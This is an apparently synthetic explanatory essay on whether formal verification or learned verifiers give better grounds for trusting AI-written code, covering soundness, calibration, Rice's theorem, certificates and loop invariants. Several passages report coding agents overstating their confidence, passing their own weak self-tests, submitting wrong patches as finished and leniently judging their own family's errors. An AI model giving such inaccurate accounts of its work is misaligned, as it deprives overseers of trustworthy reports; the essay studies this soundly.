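# Formal Specifications or Learned Verifiers: Which Gives Better Grounds for Trusting AI-Written Code

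## The question and the terms it needs

In neural code generation, a neural network writes computer programs, usually from a description in ordinary language. This is now a normal way to write software. *FeatureArc* (Wang, Wu et al., 2026) cites a collection of 13,000 real sessions with coding agents, which are language models that edit files and run commands on their own. In 37% of those sessions, the agent wrote virtually all the code that went into the project. Someone then has to decide whether to rely on that code. One approach is to check it against a specification, a precise, machine-checkable statement of what the program must do. Another is to train a second model to predict whether the code is correct. Researchers disagree about which gives better grounds for trust.

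Key, Li and Ellis (2022), in *I Speak, You Verify*, imagine a tool that reads bug reports on the code-sharing website GitHub and writes fixes for them. It gets 75% of the fixes right, and for the other 25% it writes plausible code with a subtle bug. They expect most engineers to be reluctant to use it, because it cannot detect its own failures or support its successes with evidence that a person could follow.

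If a tool attempts fixes for a hundred bug reports and marks its 25 failures, an engineer can accept the other 75 fixes unread and write 25 by hand. If the failures aren't marked, the engineer has to examine all hundred, and finding a subtle bug in unfamiliar code can be harder than rewriting the code. Key and colleagues therefore wanted a tool that returns nothing when it cannot solve a problem and, when it can, provides a certificate of correctness that a person can inspect.

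The imagined tool now exists, and it succeeds more often than in the scenario. Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) page tracks how often models fix real GitHub issues from a standard set of 500. Claude Opus 5 reached 97.00% by September 2026, and Vals AI no longer runs the test on new models. On SWE-bench Pro, a harder set, a table in R&D World (2026) lists Claude Fable 5 at 80.0%, close to the scenario's 75%.

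Agents still have trouble telling their failures from their successes. Wang and colleagues gave ten agents 73 tasks, each of which builds one software feature in several stages, and compared the agents' own final tests with hidden ones. The agent's own test passed in 73.8% of stages. Only 52.7% of those stages passed the hidden tests of the new behaviour, compared with 50.4% of all stages. For Claude Opus 5.5, the strongest of the ten, the hidden pass rate was 68.6% after a passing self-test and 68.1% after a failing one. An engineer would therefore have learned almost nothing from a passing self-test. *Confident and Wrong* (2026) calls the extreme case "silent semantic failure", in which the agent submits a well-formed but wrong patch (a proposed change to the code) on every run. OpenAI's GPT-5, since superseded, did this on 19 of 50 tasks.

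### One function in four forms

To explain the terms, suppose a user wants a function that returns the largest element of a list of whole numbers.

| Form | What it looks like |
|---|---|
| English request | "Return the largest element of the list." |
| One test | Given [3, 1, 2], the function must return 3. |
| Formal specification | For every non-empty list *xs*, the result *r* is an element of *xs*, and *x* ≤ *r* for every *x* in *xs*. |
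| Learned verifier's score | 0.93 |

The formal specification has a precondition, which must hold before the code runs (the list is not empty), and a postcondition, which the code must make true when it finishes (the result is in the list and no element exceeds it). The English request did not cover the empty list. Anyone who writes the formula has to notice this gap, since an empty list has no element to return.

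Both halves of the postcondition are necessary. Without "no element exceeds it", a function that returns the first element would qualify. Without "the result is in the list", a function that adds up the absolute values of the numbers would qualify. Brun, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Engineering Trusted Software*, make a similar point about sorting, where the formal specification must say both that the output is in order and that it is a rearrangement of the input. They use "specification" broadly. A test is a partial specification because it fixes the behaviour on only one input, and some specifications stay unwritten because everyone assumes them, such as that the program should not crash or run for ever.

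A learned verifier is a trained model that scores or judges whether a program is correct. Its input is the request and the code, and may include the surrounding project. The 0.93 is its estimate of the probability that this function does what the user asked.

### What each check covers

A faulty version of the function goes through the list and keeps track of the largest number so far, starting from 0. It correctly returns 3 for [3, 1, 2], but for [-5, -2] it returns 0, which is not in the list.

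The single test covers one input, and the faulty function passes. That is a false accept, a wrong program that a check lets through.

A property-based test checks the general rule from the formal specification on many generated lists. Its coverage depends on the generator. Suppose the generator produces lists of ten numbers, each as likely to be negative as positive. Only one such list in 1,024 is entirely negative, so a run of 100 lists misses the bug about nine times in ten. With a generator that produces mostly very short lists, the test would find the bug almost at once.

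A proof covers every non-empty list, including lists nobody would think to try. No valid proof exists for the faulty function, because [-5, -2] is a counterexample.

A learned score does not cover inputs in this sense. The verifier may give the function a low score because its training included many examples of the start-from-zero mistake, or it may return 0.93 because the code looks ordinary. Either score is an overall assessment of the code, from which we can't derive a set of lists on which the function is sure to work.

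Running a test and verifying a proof are both symbolic checks, meaning that they follow explicit rules and that anyone can repeat them and see what produced the result. But a symbolic check is not necessarily a proof. Key and colleagues had a language model write logical relations as specifications. For a function that subtracts one list from another, the relation required the output to be as long as the inputs and each element to be the correct difference. This relation applies to any two lists of equal length, but the test harness in their example tried it on only one pair, [1, 2, 3, 4] and [10, 9, 8, 7], so a pass shows only that the program is correct for that pair.

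Even where a proof exists, it may not show that the code is correct. *Trust the Spec, Not the Code* (2026), a case study of AI-assisted online banking software, proves properties of the specification but does not prove that the generated code follows it. The running program contained assertions, built-in checks that raise an alarm when a rule is broken, but these catch violations only on the paths the program actually takes.

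### Sound, complete and calibrated

A checker is sound if it never accepts a program that violates the stated property, and complete if it accepts every program that satisfies it. The single test is unsound, since it accepted the start-from-zero function. It is complete, because any function that meets the specification must return 3 on [3, 1, 2]. A test that required a particular error message for the empty list would be incomplete, because the specification does not cover empty lists and the test would reject functions that satisfy it.

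Real test suites have both faults. *SWE-ABS* (2026) strengthened the tests of SWE-bench Verified, and *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) reports that the stronger suite rejected 2,184 of 11,041 patches that had passed the original one. A manual reading of 100 rejected patches attributed 47% to logic errors and 35% to incomplete fixes. On 53 of the 500 tasks, the new tests were too strict because they required details specific to the official fix, and the team had to revise or remove them.

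*How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026) tried AI reviewers on 90 patches, of which tests had labelled 60 wrong and 30 correct. After checking by hand, the researchers changed eight labels from wrong to correct, seven of them because the failing test required something the bug report never mentioned, such as the name of a helper function. They changed three others from correct to wrong because they found an input that the official fix handles and the patch does not. So when a paper reports how often a verifier is "right", the labels used to score it often come from an imperfect check.

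A proof checker is sound if its core, its model of the machine and the stated assumptions are right, but in practice it is not complete. A function that sorts the list and returns the last element is correct, yet a verifier may reject it until someone supplies a proof that the sorting works. A rejection therefore means only that the code has not been shown to be correct.

Learned verifiers are generally neither sound nor complete, so calibration is the fairer standard for them. Scores are calibrated if, for example, about 93% of the programs scored 93% are correct. About seven in a hundred such programs would still be wrong, and the score doesn't identify which ones. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested three models, all since superseded, on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro. Each model estimated the chance that a patch written by the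 same model was correct. GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates averaged 73%, but 35% of the patches were correct. Gemini 3 Pro's estimates averaged 77%, but 22% were correct.

Besides being calibrated, a verifier has to score correct programs above wrong ones. A verifier that gave every fix from the imagined tool a score of 0.75 would be perfectly calibrated but useless. Kaddour and colleagues measured how well reviewers separate correct programs from wrong ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. The ordinary reviewers scored between 0.51 and 0.58.

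### The two positions

People who favour formal checks argue that a proof can rule an error out, while a learned verifier can only judge it unlikely. If a mechanical verifier accepts the proof, the code is, as *Verus-SpecGym* (2026) puts it, mathematically guaranteed to satisfy its specification, whether a careful engineer or an unreliable language model wrote it. A person can also read the property that was proved. A score from a trained judge offers neither advantage, and Key and colleagues doubt that one inscrutable network can justify trust in another. Brun and colleagues point out that formal methods already protect serious software, such as a verified compiler that Airbus uses for aircraft control systems and verified cryptographic code in Firefox, Chrome and Android. The traditional objection is the labour of writing specifications and proofs, and they answer that the models that now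 write code can learn to write these too.

One argument for learned verifiers is that users supply bug reports in English and hardly ever supply formulas. A trained model can use such a report as it stands to judge a patch to almost any program. In the experiments of Kaddour and colleagues, an ordinary review cost $0.23 per patch. By contrast, the verified compiler needed roughly 100,000 lines of proof for 42,000 lines of code, and Brun and colleagues acknowledge that a complete formal specification often takes more code than the system itself. Key and colleagues, who have doubts about learned judges, concede that formal logic is less accessible than natural language. Some decisions also don't require certainty. With a well-calibrated score, a team could accept high-scoring patches automatically and send low-scoring ones to human reviewers. Kaddour and colleagues describe this arrangement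 and warn that it becomes dangerous when the calibration is poor.

### Three questions that are easy to confuse

Part of the dispute comes from treating three questions as one: whether the code meets the specification, whether the specification matches what the user intended, and whether a person should rely on the result.

Code and specifications are both precise objects, and formal checking is strongest at determining whether the code meets the specification. Tests check this only for the inputs tried, while a proof covers all inputs. But as *AuXSpec* (2026) notes, the guarantee then depends on whether the specification captures the problem.

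Whether it has done so is much harder to settle, because the intention exists only in loose English and in somebody's head. Suppose the user's numbers came out of a spreadsheet as text. In alphabetical order "9" comes after "10", so a function proved to return the largest element under that order will return "9", which is the wrong answer for the user even though the proof is valid. Such mismatches are common even in tests that experts use to rank models. An audit for *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) flagged 200 of 731 tasks. Some had tests that contradicted the written instruction, and others had tests that required names or behaviour missing from it.

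A learned verifier has the same problem, but it is harder to see. It has to interpret the request and judge whether the code fulfills it, and it returns one score for both. Nobody can tell from a score of 0.93 whether the missing 0.07 reflects uncertainty about the code or about the request.

Whether to rely on the result depends on what happens if it is wrong. For a function that sets the height of a chart, 0.93 may be enough. For one that picks the highest safe dose of a drug, someone should read the specification before relying on even a proof. Brun and colleagues distinguish trust, a person's attitude, from trustworthiness, a property of the software. People can trust software that isn't trustworthy, and they cite research in which people given incorrect generated code often chose to use it. In Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026), 48.0% of 14,304 respondents trusted the output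 of AI tools when they could easily verify it, but only 6.6% trusted it for many tasks including important decisions at work.

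## The argument that one neural network cannot guarantee another's code

A language model can write many candidate programs for the same problem, and a second network can then score them and put the most promising one first, which is called reranking. Li, Key and Ellis (2022), in *Toward Trustworthy Neural Program Synthesis*, a revised version of *I Speak, You Verify*, grant that reranking makes code generation more accurate. But they call it a "suboptimal trust-builder" because "an inscrutable neural network cannot guarantee the correctness of another inscrutable network".

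Li and colleagues recommend only that properties that a machine can check by explicit rules and that a person can understand "should play a role". In their own system, a language model writes 100 candidate programs, along with candidate tests and logical relations, and the system runs the programs against these checks. A logistic regression then adds up a few weighted quantities, such as the share of tests a program passes or the number of other candidates that behave the same way, and converts the total into a probability that the program is correct. The choice of which program the user sees therefore still depends on a learned predictor. People can read its weights, which makes it much easier to understand than a language model, but its approval does not guarantee that a program is correct. Li and colleagues concede that such an approach can never earn the same trust as a program derived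 from a formal specification that a person wrote.

### The premises

Written out in full, the argument runs as follows:

1. A check guarantees that a program is correct only if acceptance entails correctness, given stated assumptions.
2. To show that acceptance entails correctness, one needs an argument that covers every program the check could accept and every input to each of those programs.
3. Nobody has such an argument for an inscrutable network.
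4. So acceptance by an inscrutable network does not guarantee that a program is correct.

A "guarantee" here means that every program the verifier accepts is correct. Because this must hold for all programs, a good track record is not a substitute. If a verifier has judged 10,000 programs and never accepted a wrong one, that is a reason for confidence about similar programs, and statistics can turn it into a bound on the average error rate, but the verifier could still accept a wrong program of a new kind. A neural network computes its score by arithmetic on millions or billions of learned numbers, and nobody knows how to prove from those numbers that it accepts only correct programs.

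The argument doesn't depend on what generated the code. Its conclusion would be the same if a careful engineer had written the code. The words "another inscrutable network" add nothing to the logic, though they make the sentence memorable.

The argument is valid, but it rules out only a guarantee, and a learned verifier can still give very good evidence that code is correct. Suppose the imagined tool that gets 75% of its fixes right is paired with a verifier that accepts 95% of the correct fixes and 1% of the wrong ones. Out of 10,000 fixes, the verifier accepts 7,125 correct ones and 25 wrong ones, so an accepted fix has about a 99.7% chance of being correct, up from 75% without the verifier.

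To conclude that a learned verifier gives worse grounds for trust because it offers no guarantee, one must also assume that an available formal check would let through fewer harmful errors. This is sometimes true. But if the only formalised property is that the program does not crash, and most of the harmful errors are wrong results, a proof of that property may protect the user less than a decent score from the learned verifier. Whether the assumption holds depends on the code, the property and the verifier, so it has to be tested by measurement.

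Li and colleagues start from a different premise, that a user can confidently accept or discard a program only if the system explains what the program computes. On this view, a readable check has a value that an opaque score lacks, even when the score is more accurate.

### Rice's theorem

The mathematical limit on what any program can find out about other programs does not strengthen the argument, because it applies to symbolic checkers as well as neural networks.

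The argument begins with the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program would eventually stop on a given input. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can always answer this correctly for every program and input. Suppose such a procedure existed. A programmer could use it to write a program, D, that takes the text of any program and checks whether that program would stop when run on its own text. If it would, D loops forever, and if not, D stops. When run on its own text, D would then stop if and only if it did not stop, which is a contradiction.

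In his 1951 doctoral dissertation, Henry Gordon Rice extended the result to program behaviour in general. A property is behavioural if it depends only on what a program does when it runs, such as returning the largest element of every non-empty list. Containing a loop is not behavioural, since two programs can do the same thing with and without a loop. A property is non-trivial if some programs have it and others lack it. Rice's theorem states that, for any non-trivial behavioural property, no procedure can give a correct answer for every program about whether it has the property.

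For example, no procedure can always tell whether a program correctly returns the largest element of a list. For any program *A* and input *i*, we can build a new program *T* that takes a list, runs *A* on *i*, discards the result, and then returns the largest element of the list. If *A* stops on *i*, *T* is correct. If *A* never stops, *T* never returns anything. A perfect checker could therefore determine whether *A* stops on *i* by examining *T*, which no procedure can do for every program and input.

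So any checker, neural or symbolic, must sometimes give a wrong answer, stop without an answer, or run forever. A learned verifier usually produces its score in a bounded number of steps, so if it always gives a verdict, it must be wrong about some programs. Sound symbolic checkers instead stop without an answer, even for some correct programs, and some would search forever without a time limit.

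The theorem gives no reason to prefer one technology to the other. It covers all programs, including contrived ones like *T*, and does not show how often a checker errs on the programs people write. The checkers differ in whether anyone has shown that all their failures are refusals. The designers of a sound checker choose its rules so that this holds, and they can prove it. The user of a learned verifier can raise the threshold for acceptance, which usually removes some false accepts, but has no proof that any threshold removes them all unless it rejects every program.

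Li and colleagues ran into the same limit. They note that checking a logical relation over all inputs is undecidable, so they checked theirs on only a few. Their check is therefore unsound, even though it is symbolic and readable. The important distinction is between checkers that are sound by design and all others, which include ordinary test suites as well as learned verifiers. Inscrutability still matters, because it keeps anyone from proving a network sound.

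### Could the verifying network be proved sound?

Rice's theorem does not rule out proving that one particular network is sound. For example, a network that rejects every program is sound, though useless. Engineers might also set a network's weights by hand so that it follows the rules of a proof checker, but it would then be a proof checker written as a neural network.

To prove that a learned verifier is reliable enough to be useful, someone would have to show something like that, for every request and every program, if the score is above 0.9, the program does what the request asks. Stating this theorem in a form a machine can check would require defining which programs fulfil each possible English request. People use learned verifiers largely because they have no such definition.

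The problem becomes well defined for a single task with a formal specification, such as returning the largest element of any non-empty list. One would then have to prove that every program the network accepts meets that specification, and the proof would have to cover every program text that fits into the network's input. Checking the one program at hand against the specification is easier. Proving the network sound would be worthwhile only if somebody had to check a great many programs against the same specification.

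A proof about the network also needs a checker, and that checker needs checking in turn. *Verifier Theory and Unverifiability* (2016) discusses this regress and warns that a verifier that certifies itself could contain an error that makes it do so wrongly. People who use formal methods face the regress too, and they end it by accepting some small checker without further proof, much as mathematicians accept an axiom. They can at least read that checker in full and write a second one to compare it with, but nobody can check a large network's weights in the same way.

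Another approach tries to reach soundness through training. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) studies learned verifiers, whereas earlier proof systems used hand-crafted ones. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), work of this kind examines when the equilibria of a game between a prover and a verifier correspond to valid proof systems. In an equilibrium, neither player could do better by changing its strategy alone. A theorem about equilibria does not show that a given pair of networks has reached one, so a trained verifier's soundness remains unproven.

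### Certificates from an untrusted network

The best reply to the argument is that nobody needs to trust the network, because it can supply a certificate with its answer. A certificate is extra information that lets a small trusted program confirm the answer.

*Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which an untrusted prover returns 53 as the greatest common divisor of 212 and 159, with the numbers 1 and −1 as a certificate. The checker confirms that 1 × 212 − 1 × 159 = 53 and that 53 divides both 212 and 159. Any number that divides both also divides their difference, so no common divisor can be larger than 53. If the prover had returned 51, the checker would have rejected it with any certificate, because 51 does not divide 212.

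An algorithm that supplies such evidence with each answer is called a certifying algorithm. *Proof-of-work certificates that can be efficiently computed in the cloud* (2018) describes the same division of labour in computer algebra, where an algebra system can carry out a complex calculation and a proof assistant only has to verify the certificate. A recent example is *iSMC* (2026), which adds interactive certification to a model checker, a tool that examines every reachable state of a system.

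Certificates are useful only if checking an answer takes less work than finding it. For the greatest common divisor, the checker needs two multiplications, an addition and two divisions, however long the search for the answer took. A certificate for the largest element of a list saves almost no work, because the checker has to look at every element to confirm that none exceeds the claimed maximum, and it could find the largest one in the same pass. Each of these certificates also covers only one answer, so a certificate that covers everything a program might do has to be a proof about the program.

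#### Proof-carrying code

Necula's *Proof-Carrying Code* described such a scheme in 1997 for running code from strangers. The party that will run the code, called the consumer, publishes a safety policy that sets out what the code may do, such as which memory it may read, and what must hold before and after each call. The producer writes the code and attaches a proof that it obeys the policy. The consumer then uses the code and the policy to compute the exact statement that needs proving, and checks that the attached proof establishes it. Because the consumer computes the statement independently, the producer cannot substitute an easier one.

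The consumer has to trust only the policy and a simple proof validator. It does not matter who wrote the code or how, so a neural network could replace the producer without any change to the scheme. If somebody tampers with the code or the proof in transit, validation will usually fail, and if it still succeeds, the altered code is also safe. Proof-carrying code also gets around Rice's theorem, because the validator only checks that each step of a given proof follows from the steps before, rather than working out from the program alone whether it is safe. This check always finishes, and the validator rejects code that arrives without a valid proof.

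The guarantee covers only what the policy specifies. In one of Necula's case studies, the foreign code is a hand-optimised routine that adds up the numbers in a list, but the postcondition requires only that the result be an integer, so a routine that always returned 0 would also satisfy it.

#### Self-proving models

Amit and colleagues apply the idea to trained models. They use interactive proofs, in which the verifier may put several questions to the prover, some of them chosen at random, before it accepts or rejects. Let *F* be the function that gives the one correct answer to each input *x*. A person writes a verifier *V* for *F* and proves that it meets two conditions:

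- Completeness: there is an honest prover that, for every *x*, gets *V* to accept the correct answer *F*(*x*) with probability 1.
- Soundness: for every *x*, every wrong answer *y* and every possible prover, *V* accepts *y* with probability at most *s*, the soundness error.

A model's verifiability is the probability that *V* accepts its answer when *x* comes from a given distribution of inputs. A model with verifiability of at least *β* is *β*-self-proving, which implies that it gives the correct answer with probability at least *β* − *s*.

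Verifiability is an average, so it can be high overall and low for some kinds of input. Soundness holds for each input separately, even against a prover that has *V*'s code and unlimited computing power. So if a user runs *V* on a wrong answer, *V* rejects it with probability at least 1 − *s*. The share of wrong answers among those *V* accepts can still be larger than *s*. For a *β*-self-proving model, that share is at most *s*/*β*, which is 2% when *s* = 0.01 and *β* = 0.5. Independent repetitions reduce *s* quickly. Requiring *V* to accept twice lowers it from 0.01 to 0.0001. In the system for greatest common divisors, *s* is zero, so every accepted answer is correct.

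Amit and colleagues trained a small language model, with 6.3 million parameters, to find greatest common divisors of numbers up to 10,000. Trained on answers alone, it was right 99.8% of the time but gave no certificates. Trained on examples with valid certificates, it was right 98.8% of the time and produced a certificate the verifier accepted 60.3% of the time. Reinforcement learning, in which only accepted attempts changed the model, raised the acceptance rate to 78.3%. Showing the model intermediate steps of the calculation during training worked best, raising the rate to 96.0%. With the 60.3% model, the user would have had to discard a correct answer on nearly two inputs in five because its certificate was bad. This makes the model much less useful, but the verifier still accepts no wrong answers.

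In principle, the method extends far beyond arithmetic, because interactive proofs exist for every yes-or-no problem that a computer can solve with an amount of memory polynomial in the size of the input. But somebody has to design a verifier for each task, and Amit and colleagues had to train a separate model for each one. For code, a proof assistant can serve as the verifier once a formal specification exists. Amit and colleagues count models that write proofs for Lean or Coq (now called Rocq) as self-proving. If the user provides only an English request, the verifier has no *F* to check against, so someone has to write a specification first. If a network writes it, the specification may also fail to match the request.

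The reply is consistent with the original sentence, since the guarantee comes from the checker and not from any network. But it refutes a stronger conclusion that readers might draw, that code from an inscrutable network can never come with a guarantee.

### Human reviewers guarantee nothing either

Software teams have long relied on colleagues to review code, but a colleague's approval does not guarantee that the code is correct. Necula made the same point about digital signatures. A signature shows only that a trusted person or compiler produced the code, and trusted people can make mistakes or even act maliciously. The classical theory of interactive proofs assumes a verifier that executes every check exactly. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* drops that assumption because its verifier is a person, who may make mistakes while reviewing an answer.

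A neural network cannot guarantee that another network's code is correct, but neither can a human reviewer. Anyone who rejects learned verifiers for that reason alone should also reject human code review. The argument therefore doesn't show that people are better reviewers than networks. Comparing them requires knowing how many errors each misses, how much each costs, and whether each tends to miss the same errors that the code's author makes.

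### Shared blind spots

If two reviewers each miss one error in ten, and their misses are independent, together they miss one in a hundred. If both miss the same errors, they still miss one in ten. A verifier trained on much the same text as the generator may be closer to the second case.

*Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) gives a formula for how much a shared blind spot limits a series of verifiers. Suppose a share *p* of the programs is correct before any check, correct programs always pass, and a share *b* of the wrong programs gets past every verifier. Then the share of correct programs among those accepted cannot exceed *p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*) × *b*), no matter how many verifiers are added. If 75% of the programs are correct and 10% of the wrong ones get past every verifier, the limit is 96.8%. Without a shared blind spot, adding verifiers could bring the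 share as close to 100% as desired.

Different models appear to make some of the same mistakes. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated a 1986 experiment in which John Knight and Nancy Leveson asked 27 programmers at two universities to implement the same specification, for a program that decides from radar points whether to launch a missile interceptor. The programs failed together significantly more often than independent errors would explain. The new experiment used AI agents from several vendors instead of programmers, running models that newer ones have since replaced. The agents produced 48 programs that passed 200 acceptance tests. On a million random inputs, two or more programs failed together 429 times, whereas independent failures would have produced about 115 such cases.

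Most of the faulty programs contained the same geometric mistake. The specification requires a program to determine whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius, which depends on the smallest circle that contains them. Many agents instead computed the circle that passes through all three points, which is much larger when the points lie almost on a straight line. The mistake appeared in three programming languages and in code from different companies' agents. A verifier that made the same mistake would have approved these programs.

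Diversity still helped. None of the OpenAI Codex programs that passed the acceptance tests failed in the main run. Ron and colleagues also combined the programs in every group of three and let the majority decide. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group, and the worst case fell from 10,469 to 419. But voting could not remove an error that two programs in a group shared.

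*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar pattern on multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard with 71 models, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from random choices. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, even when they came from different companies. This suggests that the problem may not fade as models improve, although agreement on multiple-choice questions may not carry over to code.

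*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) reports that models are biased towards accepting wrong solutions from themselves or their own model family, and that a verifier accepts more wrong answers the more its own answers resemble the solver's. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) measured the effect for code with three small open models, two of them from the same family. Individually, they accepted 44.5%, 60.0% and 25.7% of a set of wrong programs. All three accepted 16.4% of the programs, compared with the roughly 7% expected if their errors were independent.

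Shared training may not explain all of this excess, because some wrong programs are harder for any reviewer to spot. In *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (2026), one fixed verifier judged the answers that models of increasing size gave to school mathematics problems. It accepted 12% of the wrong answers from the smallest model and 55% of those from a much larger one, because the stronger model's errors were subtler. A verifier may therefore catch a smaller share of errors from this year's generator than it did from last year's, even if the verifier and generator have nothing in common.

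Whether a model corrects an error also depends on whose error it appears to be. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) found that when errors that models corrected in someone else's output appeared in their own, the models failed to correct 64.5% of them on average. The models had the knowledge they needed, so the failure was not caused by a gap in their training data about the subject.

It is unclear how much a team gains by choosing a reviewer from a different company. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of work by Claude Opus 4.6, ten of which were code. Two reviews by Opus in fresh sessions found 42.7% of the errors, while one such review and one by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 found 56.7%. But the mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may have come from GPT-5.4 being a stronger reviewer rather than from its being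 a different model. Also, not every model favours its own family when judging. In *Can LLMs Reason Like Automated Theorem Provers for Rust Verification?* (2026), GPT-5.2 judged whether proofs about Rust programs were equivalent and made no false accepts, whether the proofs came from its own family or from others.

A sound proof checker has no such blind spot for the property it checks, but the specification can still contain the same mistake. If an agent that confuses the two circles had also written the formal specification for the interceptor program, a valid proof would have confirmed that the program met a specification based on the wrong circle.

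## How a program is checked against a formal specification

Testing cannot show that a function returns the largest element of every non-empty list of whole numbers, because there are infinitely many such lists. In the late 1960s, Robert Floyd and Tony Hoare developed a way to check a program for every input without running it. Their method, deductive verification, reduces the check to a few logical statements called proof obligations. If all the obligations are true, the program meets its specification.

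### The loop and its invariant

A correct version of the function might look like this:

```
def largest(xs):        # precondition: xs is not empty
    m = xs[0]
    i = 1
    while i < len(xs):
        if xs[i] > m:
            m = xs[i]
        i = i + 1
    return m            # postcondition: m is in xs, and
                        # no element of xs exceeds m
```

List positions start at 0, so `xs[0]` is the first element. The variable *i* is the number of elements read so far, and *m* is the largest of them.

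In code without loops, a tool can follow every path from the precondition to the postcondition. A loop may run any number of times, so the paths never come to an end. Deductive verification gets around this with a loop invariant, a statement that is true before the loop starts and again after each pass. If *n* is the length of the list, a suitable invariant here is:

- *i* is at least 1 and at most *n*;
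- *m* is one of the first *i* elements;
- none of the first *i* elements exceeds *m*.

For the list [3, 7, 5], *i* = 1 and *m* = 3 before the loop, *i* = 2 and *m* = 7 after one pass, and *i* = 3 and *m* = 7 after two. The invariant holds at all three points.

### The three obligations

The start obligation is that the invariant holds before the first pass. Because the list is not empty, `xs[0]` exists and *n* is at least 1. The function sets *m* to `xs[0]` and *i* to 1. At that point `xs[0]` is the only element read, and it equals *m*, so it does not exceed *m*.

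The step obligation is that each pass preserves the invariant. Suppose the invariant holds and *i* < *n*, so the loop runs again and reads the next element, `xs[i]`. If `xs[i]` exceeds *m*, it becomes the new *m*. The earlier elements did not exceed the old *m*, so they cannot exceed the new, larger one. Otherwise, *m* is unchanged and is still the largest element read. In both cases *i* grows by 1, and since it was less than *n*, it is now at most *n*.

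The end obligation is that the invariant implies the postcondition once the loop stops. The loop stops when *i* is at least *n*, and the invariant limits *i* to at most *n*, so *i* = *n*. The first *n* elements are the whole list, so *m* is in the list and no element exceeds it, which is the postcondition.

This is a proof by induction on the number of passes, so it works for a list of any length. It shows that the result is right if the loop stops, but not that the loop stops. Proving that requires a quantity that shrinks with every pass and cannot fall below zero, here *n* − *i*. Verification tools also require a proof that each list access is valid, for example that *i* is a valid position whenever the function reads `xs[i]`.

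A tool can derive the obligations by working backwards through the code and replacing each assigned variable with the expression assigned to it. For example, for *i* ≤ *n* to hold after the line `i = i + 1`, *i* + 1 ≤ *n* must hold before it. But no procedure can find a suitable invariant for every loop, so a person or a language model often has to supply one.

### Where the start-from-zero version fails

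The faulty version of the function begins with *m* = 0 and *i* = 0, so the invariant must now allow *i* to be 0. On the list [-5, -2], the start obligation fails because the function has read no elements before the first pass, and *m* therefore cannot be one of them.

A programmer who believed the code was correct might loosen the invariant to "*m* is 0 or one of the first *i* elements". The start and step obligations now hold, but the end obligation fails. On [-5, -2], the loop finishes with *i* = 2 and *m* = 0, which the looser invariant permits, but 0 is not in the list. Rewriting the invariant can only move the failure from one obligation to another, because three true obligations would prove that the function is correct, and it is not.

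An obligation can fail even when the code is correct. If somebody annotates the correct function with an invariant that omits the requirement that *m* be one of the elements read, the end obligation fails. A tool could then give the same counterexample as before, the list [-5, -2] with *i* = 2 and *m* = 0. But the correct function never reaches that state, since it finishes with *m* = -2. Running both functions on [-5, -2] shows the difference, because only the faulty one returns 0.

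### Automatic solvers

Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, and Verus, a verifier for the language Rust, send the obligations to an automatic solver such as Z3. For each obligation, the solver searches for values that would make it false. For the step obligation, these would be a list and values of *i* and *m* for which the invariant holds before a pass but not after it.

If the solver proves that no counterexample exists, the obligation is true for every input. If it finds one, the programmer has to work out whether the code or the invariant is wrong. The solver may also run out of time, which leaves the obligation undecided. The tool does not accept the program in that case, so timeouts make the check incomplete but not unsound. Even a small edit elsewhere in the code can cause a timeout on an obligation that used to take a second. To help the solver finish, the programmer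 can split the function into smaller parts or state an intermediate fact.

Users of these tools must trust the solver and the translator that turns the program into formulas, both of which are large pieces of software. If the solver wrongly reports that an obligation is true, no later step will normally catch the mistake.

### Proof assistants

In proof assistants such as Lean and Rocq, a person, a search program or a language model writes the proof, and a small core program, the kernel, checks each step against fixed rules of logic. A proof of the step obligation would split into two cases, one where `xs[i]` exceeds *m* and one where it does not, and derive the invariant in each.

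Users don't have to trust the elaborate software around a proof assistant's kernel. As *Formal verification of the S-two AIR* (2026) explains, the kernel rejects any invalid proof that faulty automation produces. If the search times out, there is just no proof to check yet. Using a proof assistant usually takes more work than using a solver, because a person or a program has to write out arguments that the solver might have found by itself.

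Some shortcuts give up this advantage. Lean's `native_decide` command settles a statement by compiling and running a program, and the kernel accepts the result without checking it. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) points out that relying on such a proof means trusting Lean's entire compiler, and reports that compiler bugs have led to proofs of False, a statement that should have no proof. *The Equational Theories Project* (2025) notes that a proof of False can be used to prove any statement.

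### Symbolic checks that cover less

A type checker confirms that `largest` takes a list of whole numbers and returns a whole number. The check covers every input, but the property is so weak that the start-from-zero function passes too. Rust's richer types rule out many memory errors, and a type in Lean can express the whole postcondition, in which case type checking becomes proof checking.

Bounded model checking tests the full postcondition, but only on inputs up to a fixed size. For lists of up to five numbers, the tool writes out the body of the loop five times and uses a solver to check whether any such list leads to a wrong result. No loop remains, so nobody has to find an invariant. If each number has 32 bits, there are 2<sup>160</sup> lists of exactly five numbers, and the solver can cover them all because it reasons about formulas instead of trying each list. It would reject the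 start-from-zero function with a counterexample such as [-1], but it would accept a function that ignored everything after the hundredth element.

A property-based test checks the full postcondition on generated lists. It runs the real code on a real machine, so it needs neither an invariant nor a mathematical model of the programming language. If it fails, it gives the programmer an input that anyone can try. Keles (2026) stresses in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* that a person can easily confirm a bug report, since it concerns only one input. A proof covers all inputs, but a mistake in a definition, a model or the prover can undermine it without anyone noticing.

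### The trusted base

The trusted base of a proof is everything that has to be right for the proof to mean what people think it means. Regehr, a compiler researcher, breaks a verification argument into parts, including the program, a model that gives it a mathematical meaning, and an intuitive property that somebody wants to establish. A proof is about the model and doesn't show that the model matches the program that actually runs.

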